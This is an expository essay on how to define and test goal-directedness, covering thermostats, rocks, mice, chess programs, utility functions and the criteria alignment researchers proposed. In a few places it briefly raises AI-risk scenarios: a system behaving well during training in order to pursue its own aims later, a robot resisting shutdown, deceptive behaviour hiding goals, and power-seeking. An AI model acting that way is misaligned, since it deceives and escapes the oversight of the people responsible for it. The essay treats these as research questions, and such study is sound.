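# Test Cases and Criteria for Definitions of Goal-Directedness

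## What does it mean to test a definition of goal-directedness?

Goal-directedness is the property of pursuing a goal. A cat stalking a bird is goal-directed, while a puddle drying in the sun is not, and writers usually treat the property as a matter of degree. Philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have discussed it under the name of teleology, the study of ends and purposes. Biologists rely on it when they describe what an animal is trying to do, and artificial intelligence researchers study it to find out whether the systems they build have goals. A definition of goal-directedness should let us work out from a description of a system whether it pursues a goal, which goal, and how strongly. The several existing definitions disagree about thermostats, plants, chess programs and natural selection.

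Much of the current debate started with a series of posts that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, published in 2018. Shah was examining a popular argument that a very intelligent system will make long-term plans to achieve its goals, and so will end up working against its designers if they get those goals even slightly wrong. The argument assumes that the system has goals, and Shah wanted to know whether advanced AI must pursue goals at all. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) relies on intuition to judge what counts as goal-directed. A program that searches through possible actions and takes the one with the highest score usually seems goal-directed, but a program that picks actions because their names begin with the letter A does not. A system can also be goal-directed without this kind of search, since many people pursue goals without consulting a fixed goal in the brain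 before they act. Shah admitted to having no theory of why "human well-being" should count as a goal when "pick actions that start with A" should not.

The question has since become more practical. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of a good goal as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong goal may behave well for as long as that serves its goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades AI systems on purpose, among other things. A purely reactive system gets level 0, one that can restate a goal but easily loses track of it gets level 1, and one that keeps a goal within a single context gets level 2. The grades are meant to serve as thresholds for managing risk, so grading a borderline system wrongly could lead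 to the wrong safeguards.

### A mouse and some cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a nearly minimal example. A mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with a block of cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't. The question is whether the mouse is trying to get the cheese.

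The suspected goal is getting the cheese. A utility function represents this goal by scoring how much the mouse prefers each outcome, say +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. The mouse's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each move for each thing it may observe. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets an average utility of +1, and one that moves at random averages 0. A mouse that goes the right way eight times in ten averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and most people would say that it wants the cheese but is a little clumsy, or not very hungry.

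The exact numbers matter little, since +10 and 0 would express the same preference. MacDermott and colleagues point out that there are only three utility functions to consider here: cheese is better, cheese is worse, or the mouse doesn't care. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as easy to predict as one that always runs to it, and is naturally described as avoiding cheese.

The utility function is a hypothesis about what the mouse is after, and more than one hypothesis can fit the facts about what the mouse does (its policy). In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or only to claim it, and whether the real goal might be to stave off hunger. On a grid with one block of cheese, all of these goals predict the same moves. They conclude that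 nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Their examples don't quite support this conclusion, because we can have good grounds for saying that a mouse wants cheese even if we can't say exactly what kind.

### Looking at behaviour, looking inside

Suppose two mice make identical moves. One has a fixed reflex that turns it towards the smell of cheese. The other predicts where each move would lead and picks the one with the better result. A behavioural definition considers only what a system does or would do, so it can distinguish the mice only if they would act differently in some other situation. A mechanistic definition requires a certain kind of internal process, such as search or planning, so it can distinguish them even if they would never act differently. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*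 makes a similar distinction between predicting a system by its goals and asking how the system represents and uses a goal. Behavioural scores depend heavily on which situations one observes. MacDermott and colleagues concede that two almost identical policies can get very different scores on their measure if one early move takes them into different parts of the environment. A problem for mechanistic definitions is that very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. A system's goal may also depend partly on things outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow.

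Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 linear neural networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they infer that networks do not encode goals directly. But these networks only sorted points into classes, so they had no internal search or planning for a mechanistic definition to identify. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this crude method of examining a network's internals than against examining internals in general.

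Many behavioural definitions descend from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three stances for predicting what a thing will do, such as which move a chess computer will play. From the physical stance, one works out the move from the computer's circuits, voltages and the laws of physics, which is possible in principle but impractical. From the design stance, one assumes that the parts do what their designer meant them to do, and predicts the move by reading the program. (Evolution can stand in for the designer, as when a physiologist predicts what a heart will do.) From the intentional stance, one treats the computer as a rational agent that knows the position and wants to win, and so will probably play a good move. Dennett thought the intentional stance was justified whenever it gives better predictions or gives them with less effort, and that a system whose behaviour it reliably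 predicts has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. He applied this even to thermostats. MacDermott and colleagues turn the idea into a formula, in which a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimizes that function predicts its behaviour well. Rajcic and Søgaard note that mechanistic definitions have more in common with Donald Davidson's view, in which a person's reasons are states that cause the action.

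### How a definition fails

A standard way to attack a definition in philosophy is to find a case where it conflicts with intuition. Sehon (2008), in *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, applies this method to theories of free will by looking for an agent who is free according to the theory but intuitively unfree, or the reverse. The same method works for goal-directedness. A definition can produce a false positive by attributing a goal to something that clearly has none, such as a rock. It can produce a false negative by excluding something that clearly has a goal, such as a person whose plans are slightly inconsistent. Goal-directedness also adds a third kind of error, the wrong-goal error, in which a definition attributes the wrong goal to something that does have one. A definition would make this error if it implied that a chess program's goal is to consume electricity.

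Informal definitions tend to have problems that show up quickly. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, uses "goal-directed" to mean "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Which systems qualify depends on what "favored" means. If an observer may choose the favoured outcome, a ball rolling into a hollow qualifies. If the system itself must favour the outcome, we already need to know what it means for a system to favour something. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats having a goal as a mental state that steers behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve the goal. This excludes the ball, but it also excludes every thermostat and missile before anyone has looked at how they behave.

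Defenders can respond to a counterexample by amending the definition. On one crude definition, a system pursues a goal if nothing else it could do would serve that goal better. The mouse that always runs to the cheese qualifies. Rajcic and Søgaard replace the mouse with a stone, which also qualifies because it cannot move and so has no better option. The natural repair is to require that the system can affect the outcome, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that their own measure gives zero to any system that can't. Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. This mouse can move, but all its moves serve the goal equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard think whether it pursues the black hole depends on what "affecting" the outcome means. The crude definition therefore needs another repair, but MacDermott and colleagues' measure again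 gives zero, because every policy earns the same utility and knowing the utility function doesn't help predict what the mouse does.

The other response is to accept the odd verdict, which Sehon thinks is sometimes right. Ordinary concepts can be messy, so a good theory may get a few cases wrong. The sensible procedure is what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which one goes back and forth between general principles and judgments about cases and adjusts both. For goal-directedness, alignment researchers have collected five general tests to use alongside the cases. In *Teleology*, Tugby similarly says that theories of biological and technical function should "at least roughly" preserve the way people ordinarily use the word. An odd verdict counts more against a definition when it contradicts a firmer intuition, so giving goals to plants is a minor problem but giving them to rocks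 is a serious one.

### The standard cases

The same few examples come up often because each separates one ingredient of goal pursuit from the rest. The verdicts below are those that writers on the subject tend to give, and they are based more on those writers' intuitions than on surveys.

| Case | Usual verdict | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| A rock lying on the ground | No goal | Whether a definition excludes anything at all |
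| A thermostat keeping a room warm | Disputed; many people allow it a goal in a thin sense | Correction of disturbances, with very little going on inside |
| A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl | No goal | Arrival at the same end state from many starting points |
| A bottle cap keeping a drink in | No goal of its own | A useful result that the object does not work towards |
| A lookup table listing a good chess move for every position | Usually no goal | Skilled behaviour with no search behind it |
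| A chess engine | The goal of winning the game | Search by an explicit objective, in a very narrow world |
| Evolution by natural selection | Usually no goal, with dissent | Results that look designed, without foresight |
| A person who wants to quit smoking and lights up | Goals, though conflicting ones | Whether pursuing goals requires consistency |

### Sehon's ladder

Philosophers were arranging such cases in order before Shah's posts appeared. Sehon's 2005 book *Teleological Realism* contains a graded list, which *Do Plants Have Goals?* (Meacham 2018) reproduces. The list runs from a rock lying still to a marble rolling down the side of a bowl, a heat-seeking missile turning north, a plant bending towards sunlight, a spider crossing its web, a cat climbing a tree, and a person called Jackie walking to the kitchen. The question in each case is whether the thing has a goal.

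Jackie is clearly goal-directed, since she wants a drink, and the rock clearly isn't. Sehon's 2008 paper argues that when people explain an action by its goal, they look for the account that makes the agent as rational as possible. The behaviour must suit the goal, and the goal must be of some value to the agent. If the rock's only desire were to obey the laws of physics, its behaviour would always suit that goal perfectly, so the first requirement alone would make it a flawless agent. The rock fails only because obeying physics is of no evident value to it, and because an agent, in Sehon's view, needs a complex set of goals, "a life".

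Sehon also looks at what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. Someone blushes when he hears an embarrassing story about himself. Even if blushing happened to serve one of his goals, he would have blushed without that goal, so the blush is not goal-directed.

The lower and upper cases, the marble and the spider, are easy to classify. The marble only responds to gravity. The spider runs to the prey caught in its web, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Harry Frankfurt for the view that a spider's leg movements have a purpose for the spider, even though nobody would credit it with deliberate plans. The missile is harder to classify because it behaves as if it had a goal, but on Meacham's reading the goal belongs to whoever programmed it.

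People disagree about the plant. Sehon is uncomfortable treating it as an agent that aims at sunlight. Meacham's wife, a gardener, would have no such qualms, and Meacham objects that the intuitions of a philosophy professor in Maine are a poor sample of humanity. He asks what a hunter-gatherer in Brazil would say. He also reports an experiment by the ecologist Monica Gagliano on 56 mimosa plants, which fold their leaves when touched. Gagliano dropped the plants fifteen centimetres, sixty times in a session. Some began to reopen their leaves after four to six drops, and they still ignored the drops 28 days later, though shaking made them fold again. This is good evidence that the plants learn to ignore a harmless disturbance, but much weaker evidence that they aim at anything. Tugby counts snake plants as arguably goal-directed and thinks the water cycle might qualify too.

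Asking more people whether a sunflower has a goal might not settle the question. Rose argues in *Mentalizing Objects* that people by default read intentions and goal-directed processes into events that involve no agent. If so, a widespread readiness to see a goal in a sunflower may be due more to this default than to the flower, and a test should give less weight to the cases where people hesitate than to the rock and Jackie.

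Sehon polled the undergraduates in a philosophy of mind class on how free two actions are: lighting a cigarette against one's own better judgment, and eating twenty cookies because a genetic defect makes one ravenous. On a five-point scale from completely free to completely unfree, 13 of the 18 answers in each case fell somewhere in the middle. The class was small and the question was about freedom, but Sehon ties freedom to goals. Sehon argues that goal-directedness comes in degrees because one can make more or less rational sense of what a person does, and that freedom, which depends on the same thing, must come in degrees too. The students' answers fit that view. If it is right, no definition that allows only yes or no can classify the smoker correctly.

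## What should a good definition deliver?

Test cases show where a definition goes wrong, but we need general criteria to work out what it should do in cases nobody has thought of yet. In 2021, three alignment researchers reviewed the writing on goal-directedness in philosophy, psychology and AI, and drew from it five criteria for any proposed definition.

The reviewers did not endorse all five properties. When Shah summarized the review as a list of properties that a goal-directed system should have, one reviewer objected that they had only extracted these from the literature, as points that anyone proposing a definition would have to discuss. Shah changed the wording. In the spirit of reflective equilibrium, the reviewers would let a definition contradict one intuition if most of the others solidly supported it. They also assumed that some systems are more goal-directed than others, but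 not that every pair can be ranked.

### Which goals count

A definition of goal-directedness can't count every utility function as a goal. As Shah pointed out, any behaviour fits some utility function, so such a definition would make everything goal-directed and fail the first test. A definition must either restrict the set of utility functions or describe goals in some other way. Utility functions are still the obvious candidates for goals, and AI researchers have a particular reason to like them. According to a well-known argument, an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility has incoherent preferences, which others could exploit, and a superintelligent system would presumably not let that happen.

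The most popular restriction on utility functions is simplicity. A utility function that reproduces every detail of a system's behaviour is about as complicated as a mechanical description of the system, so using it has no advantage. Another proposal is to accept a class of utility functions only if the system's available actions systematically change the expected utility under every function in the class. This excludes goals that the system would achieve whatever it did. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, prefers to drop utility functions and define a system's goals in terms of its concepts, which may refer to outcomes, moral rules or its own thinking. It is then difficult to find out which concepts a system has. Some experimental work suggests that goals can be usable without being utility functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote goals as logical descriptions in a planning language, and their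 program inferred an agent's goal from its behaviour better than a standard method did. Its guesses were much like those of human observers.

A case for this test is Shah's program that picks actions because their names begin with the letter A. Simplicity alone does not exclude it, since "begins with A" is a very short rule. In the discussion of *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, a reader suggested a better reason to exclude it: a goal should not depend on how someone happens to represent the options. If we rename the actions, the program behaves differently even though the outcomes it could bring about are the same.

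### Better than a mechanical explanation

The second test comes from Dennett's intentional stance. A definition should let us explain systems by their goals. The more goal-directed a system is, the more accurate or efficient this explanation should be compared with a mechanical one.

In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark similarly defines goal-oriented behaviour as behaviour that is easier to explain by its effects than by its cause. His example is a winning shot in a football match. Newton's laws explain the flight of the ball simply, but the player's run-up is easier to explain by her wanting to score than by the motion of atoms. By this test, only the player has a goal. The test also largely answers the triviality problem, because a made-up utility function for the ball predicts nothing that Newton's laws don't predict more easily.

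A goal-based explanation can be useful without being precise. Someone who knows that the Go program AlphaGo plays to win can't work out its next move, but can be fairly sure that the move won't be terrible and that AlphaGo will beat most people.

A weakness of the test is that the comparison depends on how much the observer knows about the mechanism. OpenAI Five was a program that learned a video game by playing against itself. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* points out that anyone who knows this can guess that the program has never encountered certain tricks, such as standing still to turn invisible, and will probably handle them badly. An observer who assumes only that it wants to win could not predict this. An explanation by goals may therefore be the best available because it is very accurate, or only because the observer knows too little about the mechanism. Shah thinks that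 these two situations have very different implications for arguments about AI risk. A definition that uses this test needs to specify in advance what the rival mechanical explanation may include. Otherwise, whether a program counts as goal-directed will depend on whether the observer has read its code.

### When circumstances change

Suppose two programs play perfect tic-tac-toe. One computes the best move from the board and the rules, assuming its opponent will do the same. The other looks up the position in a table. They make the same moves until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row now loses. The first program still plays perfectly, while the second loses to any moderately competent opponent. Shah's post uses this example to argue that when we say a system has a goal, we mean to predict what it will do in situations we haven't seen.

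The reviewers turned this into their third test, that generalization (adapting behaviour to changes in the environment) should increase with goal-directedness. They found nobody who rejected this, at least for systems with some competence, and psychologists draw a similar distinction between goals and habits. The test also matters for safety, because the familiar worry that a robot will resist being switched off so that it can still fetch the coffee is a prediction about how it will behave in a new situation.

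The test doesn't specify which changes a system must cope with. The first tic-tac-toe program adapts because it receives the new rules. Without them, it would go on trying to get three in a row, and we would hardly conclude that it had never been trying to win. A fair test therefore has to consider what the system could have found out. Passing the test also doesn't show that a system has the goal its designers wanted, since a system can adapt just as well in pursuit of the wrong goal.

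### How far ahead a system looks

Outside AI safety, hardly anyone requires a goal-directed system to care about the distant future. An animal that considers only the next few seconds can have desires, in Dennett's sense, as much as any other. Alignment researchers tend to disagree. Shah's examples of AI designs without goal-directedness include assistants that care only about what their supervisor wants in the short term. Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to consist of many specialized services, contrasts these with goal-directed agents partly because each service has only enough resources to consider near-term consequences. The fourth test is therefore that more goal-directed systems should have longer-term goals, which means the short-term assistant should rank low in goal-directedness.

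The reason is the kind of danger these researchers have in mind. A system that behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later has to care about what happens after training. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) distinguishes three ways AIs might end up with too much power. They might seek it as a means to other goals, seek it for its own sake, or get it without trying, for instance because people hand it to them. Most of the debate has been about the first, and a system whose goals will be finished in a minute has little use for power as a means.

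A strict requirement of far-sightedness would exclude thermostats, which respond only to the current temperature, and many animals, including the spider that runs to its prey. Treating far-sightedness as a matter of degree is easier to accept, but someone who saves half-heartedly for retirement would still, oddly, count as more goal-directed in this respect than a cat absorbed in stalking a bird.

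It is also hard to say how large a goal is. Ngo gives the example of putting a cup on a table. If this somehow required world peace, a normal person would leave the cup where it was, because the goal came with unstated context about which table and what sort of effort. Another agent might have the same goal without that context and start working towards world peace. Ngo conceded that "large-scale" may be the wrong term, since the difference lies partly in how the agent thinks about the goal.

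### Success and efficiency

A bad chess player still wants to win, perhaps as much as a grandmaster does. Dennett would attribute the player's losses to poor beliefs about the game. But someone who played completely at random would give us no reason to think that winning was their goal.

To deal with this, the reviewers distinguished ideal accomplishment, which is how much of its goal a system can achieve, from efficiency, which is how quickly it gets there. In chess, ideal accomplishment is measured by the range of opponents a player can beat, and efficiency by the number of moves the player needs. Their fifth test is that goal-directedness should require only minimal ideal accomplishment, but more goal-directed systems should be more efficient. (Mechanistic definitions can do without even the minimum, because a system may have a goal inside it that never shows in its behavior.) Requiring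 only a minimum allows AlphaGo to count as goal-directed even though its successor, AlphaZero, beat it. A definition that demanded the best possible play would imply that AlphaGo was not trying to win.

The second half is more doubtful because of quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to AI systems that maximize utility. A quantilizer picks at random from the best few per cent of its possible actions. If there are 100 actions, all equally likely by default and each with a different whole-number score from 1 to 100, a maximizer always takes the one that scores 100. A quantilizer that picks from the top ten averages 95.5 points, and a system that picks at random from all the actions averages 50.5.

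Taylor accepts losing those few points because the highest-scoring action may be extreme. An AI told to make paper clips might score best by turning as much of the universe as possible into paper clips, when its owners only wanted a successful factory. In the example, the quantilizer takes the top action one time in ten instead of every time.

The efficiency test rates the quantilizer as less goal-directed than the maximizer, although both rank their actions by the same utility function and both will usually get the paper clips made. The reviewers suggest that efficiency may have more to do with the dangers of goal-directed systems than with goal-directedness itself. The test has some merit in other cases, though. If the mouse that sometimes misses the cheese is not very hungry, its inefficiency is evidence of how strongly it pursues its goal.

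### Four definitions under the tests

The reviewers then applied their tests to four proposals. Two of them were the intentional stance itself and a more precise version, on which a system is goal-directed if the most efficient way to describe it is as maximizing some utility function. The third was a list of six traits by Ngo:

- **Self-awareness:** the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
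- **Planning:** it considers a wide range of possible plans, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- **Scale:** its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away in space or time.
- **Coherence:** all of it works towards carrying out the plan that it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

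Each trait comes in degrees, and Ngo holds that a goal-directed system must score highly on most of them but need not score perfectly on all. It should keep a goal for more than a few minutes, though not necessarily forever.

The fourth proposal is a formal measure by Vanessa Kosoy, also an alignment researcher. Roughly, a policy scores highly if some goal is much shorter to describe than any policy that serves that goal equally well.

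| Test | Intentional stance | Utility-maximization version | Ngo's six traits | Kosoy's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | Weak, with no account of what a goal is | Good, if the utility function has to be simple | Promising but hard to check | Goals are utility functions paired with prior beliefs |
| Explanation | Strong | As for the intentional stance | Good | Clear only for a perfect score |
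| Generalization | Good | As for the intentional stance | Good | Good |
| Far-sightedness | No requirement | No requirement | Required under "scale" | No requirement |
| Competence | Good | As for the intentional stance | Good | Good, with a proof that efficiency increases |

The main problem with the intentional stance is its vagueness. It doesn't specify how many errors an explanation may contain, or how to weigh accuracy against effort. People also adopt the stance very easily. ELIZA, an early chat program, did little more than spot keywords and turn users' statements into questions, yet some users became emotionally attached to it. However, Marchesi and colleagues found that people explaining a humanoid robot's actions slightly preferred mechanical explanations. The utility-maximization version removes some of the vagueness, but its supporters still have to say how to measure simplicity.

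Shah gave higher scores. Shah thinks the intentional stance already restricts goals, because a very complicated goal would rarely explain behaviour better than a mechanical account. Shah also thinks one could easily add far-sightedness to the intentional stance.

The reviewers complained that Ngo's list describes how goal-directedness comes about more than what a goal-directed system will do. Ngo defended this as an advantage, because nobody can yet observe the very advanced systems under debate, and a deceptive system's behaviour would be a poor guide to its goals. Developers who find a dangerous goal also need to know what in the training produced it. The reviewers were also surprised to find self-awareness on the list, since no other source they read required it for goal-directedness, and they left it out of their tests.

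A high score on Kosoy's measure does not guarantee that a system is easy to predict. A high score sets a lower limit on the policy's complexity but no upper limit, so a high-scoring policy may still be very hard to describe. The reviewers nevertheless considered this measure and the utility-maximization version the two most promising proposals. Neither requires far-sightedness, so the reviewers can't have given that test much weight.

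### Other lists

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, begin with living organisms and want to explain how behaviour can succeed or fail by the organism's own standards. Their requirements follow an action from beginning to end. The first, initiation, requires the goal to shape the behaviour from the start. If you come across a 50-euro note in the street, getting it was not the goal of your walk, but it is your goal when you bend down to pick it up. The second, modulation, requires the organism to be able to correct for small disturbances, such as wind or loose stones, and to switch to another strategy if something blocks the first, as when a shopper takes a different road to the grocery store.

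The last requirement, termination, concerns what happens when the behaviour stops. An organism that has reached its goal should move on to something else. One that has failed should try again, change its approach, or give up and turn to another goal that suits its wider aims. A broken washing machine that keeps repeating the same programme does none of this. An organism doesn't have to use all these abilities every time, but it must have them throughout, even if its first attempt succeeds.

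Modulation largely overlaps with the reviewers' generalization test, but none of the five corresponds to termination. Barandiaran and Rama need termination because they think of a goal as a kind of attractor, a state towards which a system tends. If a goal were only that, no system could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die, because whatever state a system ended up in would be its goal.

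The requirement is demanding. Barandiaran and Rama do not count it as evidence that success means anything to a robot when the robot stops after finishing its task, because it may just have reached the end of its instructions. By the same reasoning, a chess engine that loses, stops, and plays the next game exactly the same way is not goal-directed, although most people would say that it plays to win. This result may be acceptable in a theory of organisms, but in a general definition it is a false negative.

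Barandiaran and Rama's main example also raises a difficulty for the generalization test. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and an infant between eight and twelve months old finds it every time. Then the experimenter hides the toy in place B while the infant watches, and after a few seconds' delay the infant reaches for A again. This looks like a habit that has survived a change in circumstances, so the infant should get a low score on the generalization test. Barandiaran and Rama think that the infant does have the goal of finding the toy, but coordinates it poorly with a movement that practice has strengthened. The experimental results they cite fit this explanation well. The error becomes more likely after more trials at A, and infants do significantly better at B when they stand instead of sit, although standing presumably doesn't make them want the toy more.

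*Defining AI Agents* has the more practical aim of organizing the ways of evaluating AI agents. Its five dimensions are goal-directed behaviour, interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, and consistency over time. It divides goal-directed behaviour into intentionality, goal complexity, execution, resilience and adaptation. Some of this resembles the 2021 tests. For example, the protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari grades foresight from 0, for a system that anticipates nothing, to 4, for one that reliably compares several hypothetical futures. The measures of resilience include the percentage of multi-step tasks in which an agent recovers from its own early mistakes.

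Execution is harder to reconcile with the competence test. One measure of execution is the percentage of tasks in which the agent achieves the intended goal. An agent that completes one of ten extremely hard tasks scores 10%, and one that completes ten of ten trivial tasks scores 100%, even if the first pursued its goals much more persistently. A user typically sets the intended goal, and a high completion rate doesn't show that the agent has adopted it.

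All these lists apply most naturally to a single system, but Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to model goal-directedness as something that emerges when several agents interact. Ngo has also pointed out that a group may be more of an agent than any of its members.

### Intuitions or arguments about risk?

One commenter on the 2021 review objected to collecting criteria from the literature at all, and argued that researchers should instead look for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work. If there isn't one, the commenter reasoned, the arguments are wrong, which would be excellent news. Shah similarly wrote that searching for a definition that passes the five tests might be a good research strategy, but that the final choice should be whichever definition makes the risk argument work best. Shah considered the explanation test a reasonable account of what people mean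 by goals, but doubted that we could learn much about risk from the resulting definition.

One reviewer replied that it would be extremely hard to show that no concept makes the arguments work. People who talk about goal-directed AI seem to have a cluster of similar ideas in mind, so it is better to make that cluster precise and then see whether the arguments hold. If they fail, that is strong evidence against them. The commenter answered that a determined attempt to build a concept that rescues the arguments would be stronger evidence, or at least evidence of a different kind.

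The reviewer had already tried to derive a definition from the risk arguments, and explained in a follow-up essay why this failed. Stephen Omohundro has argued that AIs with almost any goal will try to improve themselves and become more rational, because this helps them achieve the goal. The reviewer looked for the property of goal-directedness on which these arguments rely, and each time found only that a goal-directed system tries to get better at achieving its goals, which is the idea a definition is supposed to clarify. This is a good reason not to expect the risk arguments alone to produce a definition. It doesn't count against Shah's suggestion, which is to use the arguments to choose between definitions already proposed.

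Ngo doubted that the two methods were distinct. Intuitions only about humans will probably miss important things, while intuitions about superintelligent machines already include the concern with risk. Ngo also did not expect to find a fundamental definition of agency, any more than one of tables or democracy, and thought it made more sense to treat such a concept as a loose cluster of traits and work out which ones are useful to include. The reviewer conceded that the distinction was shaky, but still wanted to start from a core concept close to human goal pursuit and adapt it to AI afterwards.

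The choice of method matters most for far-sightedness, which the risk arguments need but ordinary intuitions don't support. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* considers defining goal-directed systems as those that acquire power and resources, but concludes that this is a consequence of having goals, since power is useful for a great many of them. An argument about AI risk can still rely on that consequence. Far-sightedness could likewise be a separate premise, so that the argument would concern goal-directed systems whose goals extend far into the future. The definition itself would not need to exclude spiders for being short-sighted.

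## What separates a thermostat from a rock?

Most people say that a rock has no goal, and many say that a thermostat has one in a thin sense. A definition that equates pursuing a goal with maximizing a utility function can't separate the two if it allows every utility function, because a rock maximizes one too. This is called the triviality problem.

### How a rock maximizes utility

Shah demonstrated the problem by building a utility function out of the behaviour in question. Suppose we know a system's whole policy, so that for any history (a record of everything that has happened so far) we know what the system will do next. We can then define a utility function U that awards a point each time the system follows this policy:

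U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system gets a point at every step by following its policy, and any other policy gets fewer. If the system can affect how long it lasts, it might score higher by breaking the policy once, surviving longer and collecting more points afterwards. Awarding no points after the first deviation prevents this.

A rock lying in a field maximizes a utility function that awards a point for each second it stays there. If a horse kicks it into a ditch, we can choose a function that awards points for lying in the field until the kick, rolling after it, and lying in the ditch from then on. The same method works on whole histories. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that whatever a system does, it could have a utility function that rates the history that actually happens above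 all others. If we give the rock's actual history a utility of 1 and every other history 0, the rock is a perfect maximizer, and we can show this without knowing anything about rocks.

Requiring utility to depend only on snapshots of the world at a single moment doesn't exclude the rock, because we can give 1 to every snapshot with the rock in its place and 0 to all the others. The requirement does exclude some other behaviour. Suppose a trader pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for the original apple. If more money is better, no ranking of snapshots explains these trades.

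An older result from machine learning makes the problem worse. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from a system's behaviour which reward it is after. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the function that gives zero reward for everything, because under it no policy earns more than any other and so every policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly, but they are mathematically valid.

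Many other goals that fit a rock lie between Shah's utility function, which contains every detail of the behaviour, and the zero function, which contains none. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a rock might have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

### Three repairs

Researchers have tried to fix the definition by limiting which goals count, penalizing complicated goals, and requiring that a goal-based explanation do better than a mechanical one.

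If we require that a system can affect whether it achieves its goal, we exclude the zero function, and we exclude the rock if staying put is the only thing it can do. But someone has to decide what the rock could have done instead. If we compare it with an imaginary rock that rolls away, staying put makes a difference. Abel and colleagues think that any principle for separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones involves an arbitrary choice of this kind.

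A penalty on complicated goals doesn't rule out rocks, because "stay where you are" is about as simple as a goal can be, and the zero function is simpler still. Abel and colleagues mention Occam's razor and maximum entropy as principles that researchers have used to narrow down the possible rewards. But Armstrong and Mindermann, whose paper they cite, argue that Occam's razor isn't enough to infer the preferences of an agent that may be irrational. Maximum entropy has become the standard approach. Roughly, it assumes that a system is more likely to do what earns more reward, and otherwise assumes as little as possible about what the system will do. Under this assumption, the zero function makes all actions equally likely, so it is consistent with any behavior but doesn't help predict it.

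A rock is excluded because a mechanical explanation of its behavior is as simple as one that gives it a goal, and predicts more. The goal "stay where you are" predicts very accurately what a rock will do. But if we know that heavy things stay put unless something moves them, we can also predict what will happen when something, such as a horse, pulls the rock.

### Dennett's lectern and Dennett's thermostat

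In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) tested his own theory on the lectern in the room where he was lecturing. We could treat the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. Such an agent would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. We knew that the lectern would do nothing, and then made up beliefs and desires to match.

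Dennett's test doesn't exclude everything inanimate. An electrician once gave him useful advice on protecting a water pump from lightning, explaining that lightning always wants to take the best path to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best. Dennett grants that attributing beliefs and desires in such cases may work for the wrong reasons, but he insists that it does work a little, whereas it doesn't for a lectern.

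The thermostat is the simplest artefact that Dennett takes seriously as a candidate for having beliefs and desires. We can predict that it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" that the room has reached the temperature it "wants". Dennett would allow it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and fewer desires. But he gives these states little content, because a thermostat has no concept of heat, rooms or boilers. Its states are about a particular boiler only because someone has connected it to that boiler, and the same control mechanism could instead regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Strictly, it can only believe that some A is too F or too G, and that doing K will correct this.

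Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. We give it an eye that can recognize people huddling and shivering, an ear so people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. It chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except keeping a room warm, since an eye for shivering people, for example, is no use for controlling a train. Eventually, practically only one interpretation of the system's internal states makes sense of how it works, and we can say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room. There is no exact point at which this happens, and Dennett holds that humans differ from thermostats only in having vastly more of these connections to the world.

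Dennett's argument is about what beliefs refer to, but it also matters for goals. We can be fairly confident that a plain thermostat has a goal in the thin sense and still have little idea which goal it has. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" describes how the thermostat is installed as much as how it works. A definition based only on the control mechanism doesn't determine whether the goal concerns room temperature, water level or train speed, so it can lead to a wrong-goal error even if it correctly counts the thermostat as goal-directed.

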